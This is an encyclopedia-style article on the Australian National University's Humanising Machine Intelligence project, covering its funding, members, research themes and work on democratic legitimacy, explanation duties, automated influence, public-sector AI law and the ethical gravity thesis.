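# Humanising Machine Intelligence: the Australian National University project on moral and democratic values in AI

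## How the project was set up and who took part

Humanising Machine Intelligence (HMI) was a research project at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. Its philosophers, computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists studied how governments and companies use artificial intelligence, and how to design AI systems that respect the values of a democratic society. A team of ANU academics pitched the project in September 2018. The university launched it in August 2019 under the philosopher Seth Lazar, and by April 2023 the computer scientist Lexing Xie was directing it.

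Lazar explained the need for such a mixed team in ANU's launch announcement. He called AI a "decision technology", meaning that a system acts on a picture of the world and a set of goals. The picture comes from data, which can carry old injustices into new decisions, and the goals reflect the priorities of the people who set them. Lazar inferred that AI cannot be morally neutral, so somebody has to choose its values in a democratically legitimate way. He thought the project needed progress in philosophy and social science as much as in machine learning, because a programmer can write a value into code only after someone has worked out what the value is and what it requires.

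### A runner-up in the Grand Challenges

ANU funded HMI through its Grand Challenges scheme, an internal competition for large interdisciplinary projects. It announced the scheme in 2017 and picked the first winner, a project on personalised medicine, from about 40 applications (ANU, *Our Health in Our Hands*). The competition offered up to A$10 million (ANU, *Australia's light bulb moment*, 2018). The university wanted high-risk research that aimed for "bold leaps, rather than incremental advances" (ANU, 2019).

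HMI entered the second round and, on 19 September 2018, was the first of four teams to present at a pitch night in Canberra. One team was expected to receive the funding. A blogger in the audience thought HMI's idea shared some ground with the 3A Institute, which ANU already ran to study autonomy, agency and assurance in machines that act in the physical world (Higher Education Whisperer, *Humanising Machine Intelligence*, 2018). Four days later the blog reported that HMI had lost to a plan to capture solar and wind energy in north-west Australia and export it to Asia (Higher Education Whisperer, *Zero-Carbon Energy for the Asia-Pacific Wins ANU Grand Challenge*, 2018).

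HMI still received money, as ANU explained in 2023 in an appendix to its *Strategic Research Initiatives Governance Framework*, a document on how the university should run its big research projects. The winning teams of 2017 and 2018 received A$10 million. Two runners-up from 2018, HMI and a project on social cohesion, received funding to develop their ideas further, and ANU's colleges (its faculties) matched it with substantial money. At the launch, ANU promised HMI over A$1.5 million a year for at least the next three years, or at least A$4.5 million in total, a little under half of a winner's award. ANU did not separate the central grant from the colleges' share.

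HMI was not a winner of the scheme's contest, although ANU's launch statement describes it as funded under the scheme and its members went on calling it a "Grand Challenge project" for years. For 2019 the university chose the topic, Indigenous health and wellbeing, and assembled a group of researchers around it instead of holding a contest. The financial effects of COVID then ended new rounds.

The project launched publicly on 9 August 2019 in Manning Clark Hall on the ANU campus. ANU's Vice-Chancellor, Brian Schmidt, opened it, and the philosopher Shannon Vallor gave the keynote. Two weeks later, HMI and the neighbouring 3A Institute held a joint workshop on morality and machine intelligence. Philosophers and computer scientists spoke at the workshop, and ANU's research schools of computer science and social sciences paid for it. These details come from an early HMI text on the website of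 MINT Lab, a research group that Lazar set up later. By the time it was written, HMI had also held three sold-out public lectures and signed a research agreement with the Gradient Institute, a non-profit that develops ethical machine learning.

Sources disagree on when HMI began. ANU's 2020 call for PhD students gives the year as 2019, while UT Austin's *Humanising Machine Intelligence at the Australian National University* (2023), a notice for a talk by Xie, says the project formed in 2018 "as an intellectual collective". Both dates fit if the earlier one refers to the team, which had come together by the pitch of September 2018, and the later one to the funded project, which launched in August 2019. ANU's *Public Talk* page suggests some activity in between. It lists Toni Erskine, a scholar of international politics, as "HMI Discovery Lead" for a lecture on AI and war that she gave at the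 Department of Defence in November 2018, though the title may have been added later.

### The members

By mid-2020 HMI had ten chief investigators (senior academics who share responsibility for a research project), nine research fellows and three PhD students. The project's documented participants came from all five disciplines that ANU named in its call for PhD applicants.

| Member | Field | Part in HMI |
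|---|---|---|
| Seth Lazar | Philosophy | Chief investigator, leader at the launch |
| Katie Steele | Philosophy | Chief investigator |
| Colin Klein | Philosophy | Chief investigator |
| Toni Erskine | Political science | Chief investigator, executive team |
| Will Bateman | Law | Chief investigator from 2020 |
| Lexing Xie | Computer science (machine learning) | Chief investigator, executive team, later director |
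| Jenny Davis | Sociology | Executive team |
| Hanna Kurniawati | Computer science (robotics) | Executive team, deputy lead |
| Sylvie Thiébaux | Computer science (planning) | Member, rank uncertain |
| Robert Williamson | Computer science (machine learning) | Linked to the 2018 pitch, rank uncertain |
| Claire Benn | Philosophy | Research fellow |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Philosophy | Research fellow |
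| Damian Clifford | Law | Research fellow |
| Alban Grastien | Computer science (planning) | Research fellow |

Bateman joined after the launch. Neilson (2020), in *Law scholar named chief investigator of AI project*, reported his appointment in May 2020. He was one of ten chief investigators, although the article's wording suggests he led HMI. He worked on public law, which binds governments, and on how to apply it when a public service relies on algorithms. ANU's *Research Fellow, Humanising Machine Intelligence Project*, a job advertisement that closed in January 2022, lists the executive team as Lazar, Davis, Xie, Kurniawati and Erskine. A profile from the space research centre SmartSat CRC, *Professor Hanna Kurniawati*, gives her title as deputy lead.

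The roles of Williamson and Thiébaux are less clear. Group of Eight's *Curated* (2019), a guide to AI research at eight leading Australian universities, lists both among ANU's key people, Williamson for machine learning and Thiébaux for planning and optimisation. Williamson's photograph heads the blog post from the pitch night, so he probably helped with the bid. He left for the University of Tübingen in spring 2021, according to Cyber Valley's *Robert Williamson moves to Tübingen*. Thiébaux gave HMI as her affiliation on a paper with two of the fellows. Adding these two, Davis and Kurniawati to the six confirmed chief investigators gives ten, which matches the 2020 count, but counting these four as chief investigators is a guess based on that arithmetic.

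Several of the fellows later took posts in the same field. According to the Faraday Institute, Benn became an assistant professor at Cambridge, where she leads a master's course in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms. Kasirzadeh's later posts included a fellowship at the Centre for Technomoral Futures and then a lectureship at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the centre's *Past Academic Staff* page.

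By 2023 the project had more than 40 academics, postdoctoral researchers and PhD students, according to the notice from UT Austin, up from 22 people three years earlier. Some of that growth may come from looser counting, because HMI's membership was not clearly defined. For instance, a whole research group describes itself on ANU's *Human Centred Computing* page as a core partner in HMI's work across the colleges.

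### Three stages and four themes

ANU's 2020 call for PhD students gives the fullest account of how the team meant to work, with research going through three stages. In the discovery stage, members would find out what existing data and AI systems do and what risks and opportunities come with them. Next they would take up the foundational questions that have to be answered before anyone can build shared values into a machine. In the design stage, they would use the answers to shape technologies and the institutions around them.

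The team applied this sequence to four themes. Governance concerned how states and platforms exercise power through data and AI, and what would make that power just and legitimate. Personalisation covered the use of personal data to tailor what each person sees, pays or receives. Algorithmic ethics dealt with machines that act without a human decision in between, such as robots and autonomous vehicles. Work on human-AI interaction started from the observation that a system that is morally perfect in isolation can still do harm once people with ordinary habits and biases use it.

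The work on personalisation shows how the project's stages were meant to connect. In the discovery stage, members studied online behavioural advertising as both a legal and a political problem, asking whether existing consumer protection law is adequate and whether people should object morally to personalised advertising and "dark patterns", designs that influence users who often do not notice. Other members studied how large platforms allocate attention and how YouTube's recommender system works. In describing the YouTube work, ANU assumes that the system funnels people towards more extreme political views, which is the sort of claim that a discovery stage ought to test. The team also planned to study whether filter bubbles form on Reddit and when a varied group of participants there reaches consensus.

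The team recognised that personalisation has benefits and wanted to reduce its downsides without getting rid of it. Its foundational questions included whether a recommender system could offer people things they did not know they wanted while respecting their privacy. Algorithms will distribute attention in any case, and people who get none suffer for it in real life, so the team also asked what a fair distribution would be. Other questions were how to rethink free speech now that communication costs almost nothing, and how a platform that supplies all of someone's information could use that position to strengthen democracy.

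For the design stage, the plan was to work with partners, mostly companies. The call gives the example of whether, and how, an insurer may use data and AI to set personal prices. Answering that question requires facts about what insurers' models do and a view of what is fair when two customers carry different risks, so it is understandable that it had to wait. In 2020 only the discovery stage of this theme had produced research, and the design work was still only planned. The work on attention continued, and in 2023 Xie was presenting research on how online items drive attention to each other, using mathematics that links the small actions of individual users to the objective a platform implicitly pursues.

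The other themes had the same structure. In governance, the discovery work included checking whether automated decisions in the public sector comply with public law, and comparing data protection rules in China, Australia and Europe. In the foundational work, the team asked why people are owed explanations for decisions that affect them, and how machine learning could supply them. For the design work, the team hoped to draft model regulation and advise ANU on its own handling of data. In algorithmic ethics, the team found that moral philosophers had no counterpart to AI researchers' mathematical theory of how to choose a sequence of actions under uncertainty. The team also asked whether a machine should aim at moral truth or give due weight to people's disagreement about it. In human-AI interaction, a central question was whether relying on machines weakens people's own skill in moral judgement.

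### How the disciplines worked together

Some of HMI's arrangements made it harder for its members to work separately, as often happens in university projects that involve several departments. The team met every week, alternating between a public seminar called Data, AI and Society and work-in-progress meetings of the groups on the four themes. PhD students were based in their home discipline, and an HMI member from that discipline chaired their supervisory panel, but each panel also had to include at least one team member from another discipline.

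The project hired fellows on a similar principle, preferring specialists who would talk to each other over generalists. In its 2021–22 advertisement, ANU asked above all for excellence in one relevant discipline and did not require an interdisciplinary background. Applicants had to be ready to engage with scholars from other fields, and the two-year job included convening seminars and international workshops.

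Grastien, who works on AI planning, and the philosopher Kasirzadeh taught a course together, "Advanced Topics on Artificial Intelligence", in the computer science school. According to ANU, students learned techniques for making decisions under uncertainty and the moral and sociological implications of such decisions. In the second semester of 2021, Sarita Rosenstock convened another course, on philosophy, AI and society, with Pamela Robinson and Mario Guenther.

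*Computing Plans that Signal Normative Compliance*, by Grastien, Benn and Thiébaux, shows more clearly what the mixture could produce. In its example, a truck has to deliver a package and return to its depot, and it may not cross a certain zone while carrying the package. The most efficient permitted plan is to go around the zone on the way out and drive back through it empty. Suppose an observer learns only that the truck passed a checkpoint on the road around the zone, not when or in which direction. That report would also fit a truck that drove through the zone loaded and returned by the road around it. The truck has obeyed the rule, but the observer cannot tell, and may distrust it or step in needlessly.

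Their solution is to have the machine choose a plan that is visibly permissible. The planner computes the cheapest permissible plan, π_p, and then the cheapest impermissible plan that would look identical to the observer, π_i. It accepts π_p only if

cost(π_i) − cost(π_p) ≥ δ,

where δ is a margin fixed in advance. When the forbidden plan costs that much more, a rational agent would have had no reason to follow it, and the observer can rule it out. When the gap is too small, the planner excludes that pattern of observations and starts again. In the truck example the two trips use the same roads in opposite directions, so presumably they cost the same and the planner has to look for another route. The method has a price in computation. Deciding whether any acceptable plan exists is EXPSPACE-hard, which means that in the worst case the memory a computer needs grows exponentially with the size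 of the problem. The philosophical part of the work is the claim that obeying a rule is not enough and that an agent should also let others see that it obeys. The planning research turns that claim into something a machine can check.

HMI also served as a base for externally funded work. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence* page lists a grant of $233,680, from July 2021 to June 2024, for a partner project on whether automation erodes people's moral abilities. Lazar directed the project with Benn as co-director, and Klein, Davis and Erskine were its chief investigators. In ANU's project description, also titled *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, the applicants offered HMI's engineers, social scientists and project manager as a resource. They described HMI's central task as the technical challenge of designing moral AI. HMI's goal in the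 later job advertisement was broader, because the systems to be designed were "sociotechnical", meaning they included the people and rules around the software.

### ANU's review of its research initiatives

In its 2023 framework, ANU briefly assessed the projects it had funded over the previous five years. It found that they fitted its values well and had built strength in areas of national importance. It also found that "in several cases" nobody had set expectations or measures of success at the start, that governance varied between projects, and that some initiatives had spent too little on reporting what they achieved. ANU did not name the projects it criticised. HMI appears in a footnote listing the Grand Challenge projects and in the appendix on how the scheme worked, but neither passage assesses it, so the criticism may or may not apply to HMI.

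As a remedy, ANU proposed that each initiative agree on measurable goals with the university and its own governance board. In an early draft, these goals depended on the kind of research. Teams doing fundamental work could point to citations, invited talks and jointly supervised students, while teams closer to application would need evidence that governments, companies or communities had used their results. HMI, with its three stages, had set out to do both kinds of research.

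## Who may decide the values built into AI

HMI set out to develop AI that was "democratically, constitutionally, and culturally legitimate", in the words of its 2020 call for PhD students. Lazar had given the argument for the democratic part of that aim at the launch a year earlier. As reported in ANU's announcement, it comes down to five steps:

1. AI cannot be morally neutral.
2. The people who build a system will therefore put some values into it, whether or not they think about which.
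3. Citizens disagree about values.
4. A democracy settles such disagreement by voting, and also by deliberation, public discussion, press scrutiny and review.
5. The values that people build into AI should therefore be democratically legitimate.

The first two steps are hard to dispute for any system with real consequences. A program that flags welfare claims for investigation, for example, has to balance missed overpayments against false accusations, and its designers choose that balance even if they keep the default setting. Lazar wanted people to make such choices at the start because he thought learning by trial and error could be catastrophic.

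The move from the fourth step to the fifth is weaker. Democracies leave many disagreements about values to private choice, including religion and most of what newspapers print and shops sell, though these aren't morally neutral either. The argument therefore needs another premise, that AI belongs with taxes and criminal law rather than with religion and shopping. At the launch Lazar said without argument that machine intelligence was "no different" from other matters that democracies settle, though he argued for the point later.

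The announcement also said that HMI would design AI around "Australian values". Lazar said the phrase did not presuppose what those values were or that there was one set of them. Australians disagree widely about morality, and he saw this as the reason to settle the matter democratically. His statement leaves open how the process would work. Parliament cannot vote on every setting of a recommender system, and many of the systems Australians use come from foreign companies.

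### Unjust majorities and private products

A majority can choose unjust values. If most voters wanted a welfare system that treated an ethnic minority worse, software that followed their wishes would only carry out the injustice faster. ANU's call for PhD students defines power as just if its holders use it to do the right things, and as legitimate if it is also appropriately responsive to the will of the governed. These definitions deal with part of the problem because they make justice a condition of legitimacy. The biased welfare system responds to what voters want, but it is unjust and so cannot be legitimate.

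Citizens also disagree about justice, which leaves the problem of who decides that the majority is wrong. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) separated three questions about power: what its holders use it for, how they use it, and who they are. He used "legitimacy" only for the "how" question, so the word has a narrower meaning than in the call for students. On this scheme, a democratic mandate does not make a bad policy good. He allowed that a good enough end could justify undemocratic means if nothing less objectionable would achieve a comparable good, though he thought some moral objection would remain. A majority therefore has no unlimited right to get its way, but Lazar left open which institution should overrule it.

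For Lazar, whether a company needs a public mandate for its product depends on the power the company holds through it. He defined power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. He thought that all such power needs justifying, but that the standards are strictest when the stakes are high and the holder governs, meaning that it settles, implements and enforces the norms by which an institution works. A chess program easily meets these standards without a public vote on how it plays, and customers who dislike it can buy another. A large platform has more to justify because it decides what a great many people may say and see. Platforms also enforce law on behalf of states. Governments generally shield them from liability for pirated material if they remove it promptly, so platforms remove too much and in effect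 rewrite copyright law without anyone's authority.

The company could add that its users agreed to its terms. Lazar doubted that this is enough, because one person's data allows inferences about others who agreed to nothing, and because agreement means little when the only alternative is to give up digital life. The introduction to the journal special issue *Political Philosophy of Data and AI* (2022) makes a related point: theories that find political authority only in the state miss the power of corporations that no electorate has authorised. These replies support a narrower conclusion than the one Lazar drew at the launch: the values in an AI system need democratic legitimacy when somebody uses the system to govern, and many products are not used that way.

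### Correct decisions that nobody can question

Suppose a welfare agency has an algorithm that pays every claimant exactly the right amount, but the agency keeps the rules secret, gives no reasons and hears no appeals. By the definitions in the call for students, the agency uses its power justly, because every payment is right, but not legitimately, because citizens cannot find out what the algorithm does, object to it or change it. If they thought carers should receive more, they could not tell whether the algorithm already took caring into account.

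A claimant who received the right amount may have little to complain about. Lazar thought the complaint belonged mainly to the rest of the political community, who have a right to determine who exercises power over them and how. He likewise thought that people have good reason to overthrow a wise and kind dictator simply because he is a dictator. There is also a practical worry, because people who cannot see how an agency decides have to allow for a substantial chance that it decides unreliably, so even claimants it pays correctly are not secure.

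Someone who values government only for its results will object to the agency only because of that risk. Lazar disagreed because he thought collective self-government and equality between citizens are good in themselves. Much of HMI's work on power depends on this view.

### Automated influence

The HMI fellow Claire Benn and Lazar applied the same concern to technology companies in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*. They examined the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target interventions that shape their behaviour, as happens in online advertising, recommender systems, newsfeeds and search. They took three common objections, concerning privacy, exploitation and manipulation, and compared an "interactional" version of each, about a company wronging a particular person, with a "structural" version, about the social arrangement that grows out of millions of such dealings,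 especially who ends up with power, knowledge and resources.

Suppose a company knows someone's taste in music and podcasts and the websites they visit, and its model infers the person's sexuality from this data. The usual privacy complaint is that the data belonged to the user. Benn and Lazar doubted this, because a visitor and a website produce the record of a visit together. They also considered whether people might have a right to control any data that reveals something sensitive. A right covering only data necessary for the inference would protect almost nothing, because large datasets contain the same information many times over. Extending it to any data in a set sufficient for the inference would protect far too much, including data about other people, and two people cannot both have sole control of one record. Benn and Lazar also did not think a company wrongs anyone merely by drawing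 a conclusion from data it obtained properly.

Individual consent does not help much. Data from only about a fifth of the population may be enough for a model to make predictions about the rest. Once that many people share freely, a cautious user gains almost nothing by sharing the minimum, and the only real way to refuse is to stay offline.

The structural version starts with companies' ongoing incentive to record more of life through doorbells, speakers, televisions and phones, because data is profitable. Once somebody can combine the recordings, people have no space free from observation, and states gain a powerful means of control. The few who can see the combined data also stand above everyone else, as Uber's founder did when he showed off "God View", a display of where the company's users were. This argument still relies partly on a personal claim to some unobserved life, but the threat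 to that claim comes from the whole system and can't be seen in any single transaction.

Benn and Lazar defined exploitation as using a large imbalance of knowledge, power or resources to get terms that the other party would reject if the two were more equal. They doubted that individual users are exploited, because one person's data is worth almost nothing and free digital services are a fair return. They compared a company that collects data to an art collector who buys the pieces of a priceless jigsaw from millions of owners. Many copies of each piece exist, and assembling the puzzle takes great investment, so no single seller has much of a grievance. As a group, though, users supply something extremely valuable and have no say in what happens to it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, phone location data could have helped governments understand how the virus spread, but executives at Apple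 and Google decided how to weigh privacy against public health. If users could bargain together, they would demand more of the money, the knowledge and the control.

They defined manipulation as changing people's behaviour by undermining their ability to decide, for instance by preying on their emotions or biases. The studies they reviewed suggested that targeted advertising seldom changes what a given person does, especially when much is at stake, so few individuals have a serious complaint about it. The authors were more worried about "stochastic manipulation", in which a small chance of influencing each person adds up across a population. If a message changes the vote of one recipient in 200, a campaign that sends it to a million people changes 5,000 votes, which can decide a close election. Even failed attempts do damage, because citizens stop trusting each other's opinions when they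 suspect manipulation. The authors thought that the worst manipulators online were other users, such as people spreading conspiracy theories, who gain an audience through recommender systems because their material holds attention.

The structural objections are stronger in all three cases because they cover harms that are slight for each person but large for society. They are also harder to act on, because a society has to decide together how to distribute data and power, whereas a person can press a claim against a company without anyone else's agreement. This problem led Benn and Lazar to the question of legitimacy. The usual remedy for a failure of collective action is a central authority that holds everyone to common rules. If technology companies took that role, they would gain still more unaccountable power. States already have too much power over their citizens, and their authority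 stops at their borders, while digital life crosses them. Benn and Lazar called this an impasse and proposed no institution to resolve it.

Their low estimate of individual manipulation may not hold for newer systems, since it is based largely on advertising research. Lazar himself later cited evidence that opinionated language models change the beliefs of people who write with them.

*Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, an article in *American Philosophical Quarterly*, offers a rival account. It adopts Benn and Lazar's definition but finds that there is still no thorough account of the harms to individuals and society. The author draws on research into targeted advertising and how people control their attention to reject the "control argument", which holds that automated influence sways people in ways they have little or no control over. This supports Benn and Lazar's doubts about that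 argument. But where they turned to social structure, the author explains the harm with the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's theory of value collapse, which broadly concerns the narrowing of what a person values. If this is right, Benn and Lazar's three objections do not cover a serious harm to individuals. They acknowledged that they had not included every objection, and both accounts could be true.

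### The duty to explain

The secret welfare agency is illegitimate partly because nobody outside it can check what it does. Lazar developed a duty of explanation from this idea while at HMI. *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, an early handout of the argument, includes the project's web address. In it, Lazar calls the systems in question "Automatic Authorities" because their users exercise power over what people may know, what they may have and what their options are.

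In the full paper, Lazar argued that governing power needs both fair procedure and proper authority. Fair procedure means a limited scope, clear public rules, consistent treatment, due process and a way to hold the powerful to account. Proper authority, in his view, comes from democratic authorisation. He then argued that power can meet neither standard in secret. A reasonably competent member of the community must be able to determine whether those in power meet both standards, a condition he called the publicity requirement. The powerful can satisfy it only if they are able to explain their decisions, so they have a duty to be able to explain them.

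Lazar illustrated the point with a town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, tells only those it picked and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a resident to pick up some litter. The town wanted constables and appointed this one, but the resident has no way of knowing that. Lazar concluded that the town had tried to give the constable authority and failed.

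Other philosophers had based the duty to explain a decision on the rights of the person it affects. Lazar thought that decision-makers owe explanations primarily to the whole political community, including the affected person. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) overstates his view when it summarises him as saying that explanation is not about individuals understanding their own outcomes. On his view, an agency need not send everyone an explanation of every decision, but it must be able to give one when asked, and often it can explain the system as a whole.

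Lazar wanted to know which rules a system applies, what data it learned from, and whether it treats like cases alike, rather than what happens inside a neural network. One test for equal treatment is to change a person's race in the input and see if the result changes, although he noted that the test can fail because other data can stand in for race. An explanation should also show whether a tiny change in the input would reverse the outcome, and whether the system relies on a correlation where the decision requires a cause. It should also show which people made which choices and who authorised them.

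Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that such an explanation can be sufficient without any technical detail. The government used an automated system to send debt notices to people it thought had received too much in benefits. The system averaged their income over time, so someone who worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could appear to have been earning while on benefits. Lazar pointed out that a class action brought this rule to light, and that explaining the rule was enough to show that the system should not have been applying it.

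One objection comes from medicine, where most patients would prefer a treatment that works better to one that doctors can explain. Lazar replied that medicine has clinical trials, doctors whom patients have reason to trust, and interests that doctors and patients share. These are often missing when governments and companies use AI. If a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts a new offence, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have committed it.

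Another objection is that people will game a system once they understand it. Lazar's solution was to explain such systems in confidence to elected representatives, as an army might explain its use of AI to a parliamentary committee. This is sensible, but it weakens his argument. He had said that people do not have equal relations if they cannot tell whether others treat them as equals. Citizens who rely on a committee's word cannot tell this for themselves.

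### From philosophy to public law

The Australian Human Rights Commission proposed in a discussion paper on technology that AI should comply with human rights law, minimise harm and be accountable, according to Digital Watch's *Australian Human Rights Commission explores human rights implications of AI*. HMI responded with a joint submission that identified seven areas for further work. MINT Research, the MINT Lab's website, lists the main three as the definition of "AI-informed decision-making", the demand for explanations, and the lack of a formal link between designing a system and assessing it. The definition determines which cases the rules cover, for instance whether they apply when an official reads a computer's recommendation and then makes the decision.

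HMI also advised the Australian Academy of Science on a submission to the same inquiry. In its *Submission* (2020), the Academy supported the Commission's direction, but it too asked for clearer definitions and warned of indirect effects on scientific research. The inquiry ended with a final report in 2021 (Australian Human Rights Commission, 2023). It is unclear how far HMI's advice influenced the report.

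Will Bateman did the project's most detailed legal work, and had made his basic argument before he joined. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, Bateman (2019) observed that public law assumes a decision-maker who can interpret a complicated statute, respond to changing circumstances and give clear reasons, and that it makes a human responsible by default. He advised lawyers to be sceptical of automating legal powers until the systems meet those standards.

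Humanising Machine Intelligence's news page lists Bateman and Powles's *Legal Audit of AI in the Public Sector* (2021) as the project's first policy paper. The Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, supported the work. Bateman and Powles argued that existing law is based on the assumption that officials and citizens have the same mental and physical capacities, and that AI makes this false. They found that legislators had mostly just added computers to old rules. For example, a 2001 Australian provision lets the head of the social security department use a computer program for any decision under social security law and treats the result as that official's own decision. It does not otherwise regulate how the department may use the program.

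Bateman and Powles then scored the law surrounding four systems from 0 to 4 on six criteria drawn from liberal democracy. They asked whether citizens can know how the technology reaches its results, whether specific legislation authorises it, whether the government treats people as autonomous individuals, whether the law protects basic civil rights, whether people can challenge the system before an independent judicial body, and whether there is a remedy for wrongful use.

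| System | Knowledge | Assent | Personhood | Basic protections | Contestability | Remedy | Total (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| COMPAS, a US program that predicts reoffending | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Sharing of UK patient records with Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Live facial recognition by UK police | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 |

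No system earned a point for assent, not even Robodebt, which operated while the 2001 provision was in force. The scores rate the law rather than the technology, so Robodebt scored higher than COMPAS because Australians had better ways to contest a decision and obtain a remedy. The scores are also two scholars' judgements, and adding them up lets a strength offset a failure. Police facial recognition has the highest total despite scoring zero for assent. On Lazar's view, fair procedure cannot replace authority, so a zero for assent would be a serious defect whatever the total.

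HMI had promised in 2020 to develop model regulation. Bateman (2021) did so in *Model Law on the Registration of Algorithmic Decision-Systems*, which would create a public register of these systems. Before using one, a public body would have to enter its legal authority to do so, the name of the person who supervises the system, the system's objectives and data, how the body evaluates and monitors it, and its effect on people's rights. Each entry would include a simplified description. If the body failed to register the system, any attempt to exercise legal authority through it would have "no legal force or effect". Registration would not make an otherwise unlawful decision lawful.

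The military, intelligence agencies and police would have to register too. An independent registration authority could withhold the details if publication would seriously harm the national interest, but it would have to publish its decision to withhold them.

The register would supply much of what Lazar wanted explanations to contain. It would also open the secret welfare agency to public view, although claimants would still need other laws to give them an appeal. It would not cover the newsfeeds that worried Benn and Lazar, because it applies only to bodies exercising public authority. The draft may also have a gap, because Bateman defined a decision system to include one that merely influences a decision, but defined its "use" as operation without a person's direct intervention. An agency could argue that it need not register a risk score that an official reads before deciding. A definition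 of "AI-informed decision-making" has to settle such cases.

Australians were still debating such rules four years later. The Human Technology Institute's *HTI submission Use of ADM by Government* (2025) urged agencies not to automate decisions where the results are likely to be unlawful or, except in unusual circumstances, where a system would replace an official's discretion. AUSPUBLAW's *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making* (2025) discussed fears of a "Robodebt 2.0" in response to a book by Ng, who puts more weight on managerial controls inside agencies than on outside legal checks. Fraser and Stardust (2025), in *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, thought that new regulation faced political and geopolitical obstacles, and that accountability would have to come at least partly from enforcing existing law. They looked to public interest litigation, which had exposed Robodebt's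 averaging rule, to do this.

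## Bias, everyday moral judgement and moral skill

Once people have decided democratically which values an AI system should have, those values must still be put in a form that a machine can use. This is harder because, as HMI found, moral philosophy has no counterpart to AI's theory of sequential choice. In that theory, a programmer gives each step a numerical reward, and the system looks for the policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) with the highest expected total reward.

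Suppose each flight in a fleet of delivery drones has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. Most people would allow one flight, but over a million flights the chance of at least one death is about 63%. A moral theory that judges one act at a time may permit every flight, while a theory that forbids any risk of killing permits none. Adding up rewards covers the whole series, but someone must first put a number on a death and accept that enough parcels could outweigh it. In ANU's call for PhD students, HMI's members also asked whether a machine should meet a higher standard than a person in the same position, and whether a computer could work out the answer in a reasonable time. Researchers are still working on how to test such systems. *MoralityGym* (2026), for example, is a benchmark for moral alignment in agents that make decisions in sequence.

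### Good code for a bad goal

A finished theory would not make every system ethical, because some systems have the wrong purpose. Kasirzadeh and Klein (2021) made this argument in *The Ethical Gravity Thesis*, with HMI's support, using the example of a programmer at a predatory payday lender. The lender earns most from people who never quite repay their loans but don't go bankrupt. The programmer can remove race from the data, optimise a recognised measure of fairness and document the model thoroughly, but the system will still pick out vulnerable people and keep them in debt, because the lender's profit depends on it.

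To generalise from this case, Kasirzadeh and Klein borrowed a framework from the vision researcher David Marr. Accounts of Marr usually describe three levels of analysis: what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the hardware it runs on. Kasirzadeh and Klein put the system's goal above these as a fourth level, which they thought Marr's work already contained. They also broadened the lowest level to include training data and auditing.

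| Level | Marr's example: seeing edges | The payday lender |
|---|---|---|
| Functional (the goal) | Detect the edges of things in order to survive | Profit from borrowers who stay in debt |
| Computational (the mathematical task) | Find where brightness changes most sharply | Predict which applicants will bring in the most money |
| Algorithmic (the procedure) | Apply filters to small patches of the image | Run a particular classifier on the applicants' data |
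| Implementational (the details) | Nerve cells in the visual system | Program, training data, logs |

The ethical gravity thesis holds that an ethical problem at one level will normally persist at every level below it. Lower levels can add new problems but can't reliably remove those from higher levels. Kasirzadeh and Klein used "ethical problem" to mean bad effects such as harm or exploitation, whether or not anyone intended them.

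Their first argument is that any way of carrying out a goal must do everything the goal requires, in some more specific way. Sorting a list of titles is one way to alphabetise books, and a particular sorting algorithm is one way to sort the list, so the algorithm must do everything that alphabetising the books requires. If the lender's goal requires keeping people in debt, any code that achieves the goal must keep people in debt too.

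But code does not always do what its owners want. A programmer might quietly make the lender's model turn away the most vulnerable applicants. The second argument is that such a fix is unlikely to last, because code reviews catch departures from the specification, managers notice lost profit, and programmers who don't deliver can lose their jobs. Kasirzadeh and Klein pointed to COMPAS, an American program for predicting reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled Black people as risky more than twice as often as white people. Four years later the program was still on sale, and the company responded to the question of racial bias on its website by stating that race was not an input. Kasirzadeh and Klein inferred that this answer satisfied the criminal justice agencies that bought the program.

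They took a contrasting case from a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. An American system for allocating extra medical care had a reasonable goal, to help the patients who would benefit most, but its designers used predicted costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients received less care than white patients with the same needs, so they cost less, and the system underestimated how ill they were. Black patients made up 18% of those selected for extra care, when an unbiased system would have selected about 47%. The fault lay in the mathematical task rather than the goal, so a better choice of what to predict could fix it. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) also traces bias to several stages, including the data, the design of the algorithm and the building of the model.

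ANU's research portal lists only six citations of *The Ethical Gravity Thesis* in the Scopus database, so the idea has probably had little testing in print. One weakness is that it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. Kasirzadeh and Klein included laws and social practices in the functional level, so if a cap on interest rates made the lender less harmful, they could call the cap a change at the top level. If a programmer found an equally profitable model that hurt fewer borrowers, Kasirzadeh and Klein could reply that the goal had never required the extra harm. The claim that unofficial fixes don't last is easier to test, but they supported it with COMPAS and general observations about organisations, not with a count of how many fixes survive.

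They also conceded that lower levels can limit the choices available at higher ones. If a team can afford only free datasets and all of them are biased, paying for better data may give the team new options. Engineers can therefore help indirectly, even when they can't fix a bad goal themselves. The thesis is most useful when a project's designers ask whether the system could still do its job without the harm. The medical system could, but the payday lender could not.

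### What people argue about

Designers with a decent goal still need to know which moral considerations come up in ordinary life. Philosophers' examples are a poor guide because they tend to isolate one stark conflict, such as whether to kill one person to save five. For *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022) studied r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict they have had and ask whether they were in the wrong. The Australian Research Council partly funded the work, and the authors thanked HMI for comments and discussions. UT Austin's notice of Xie's talk lists the research on the forum among the projects that HMI "enabled or accelerated".

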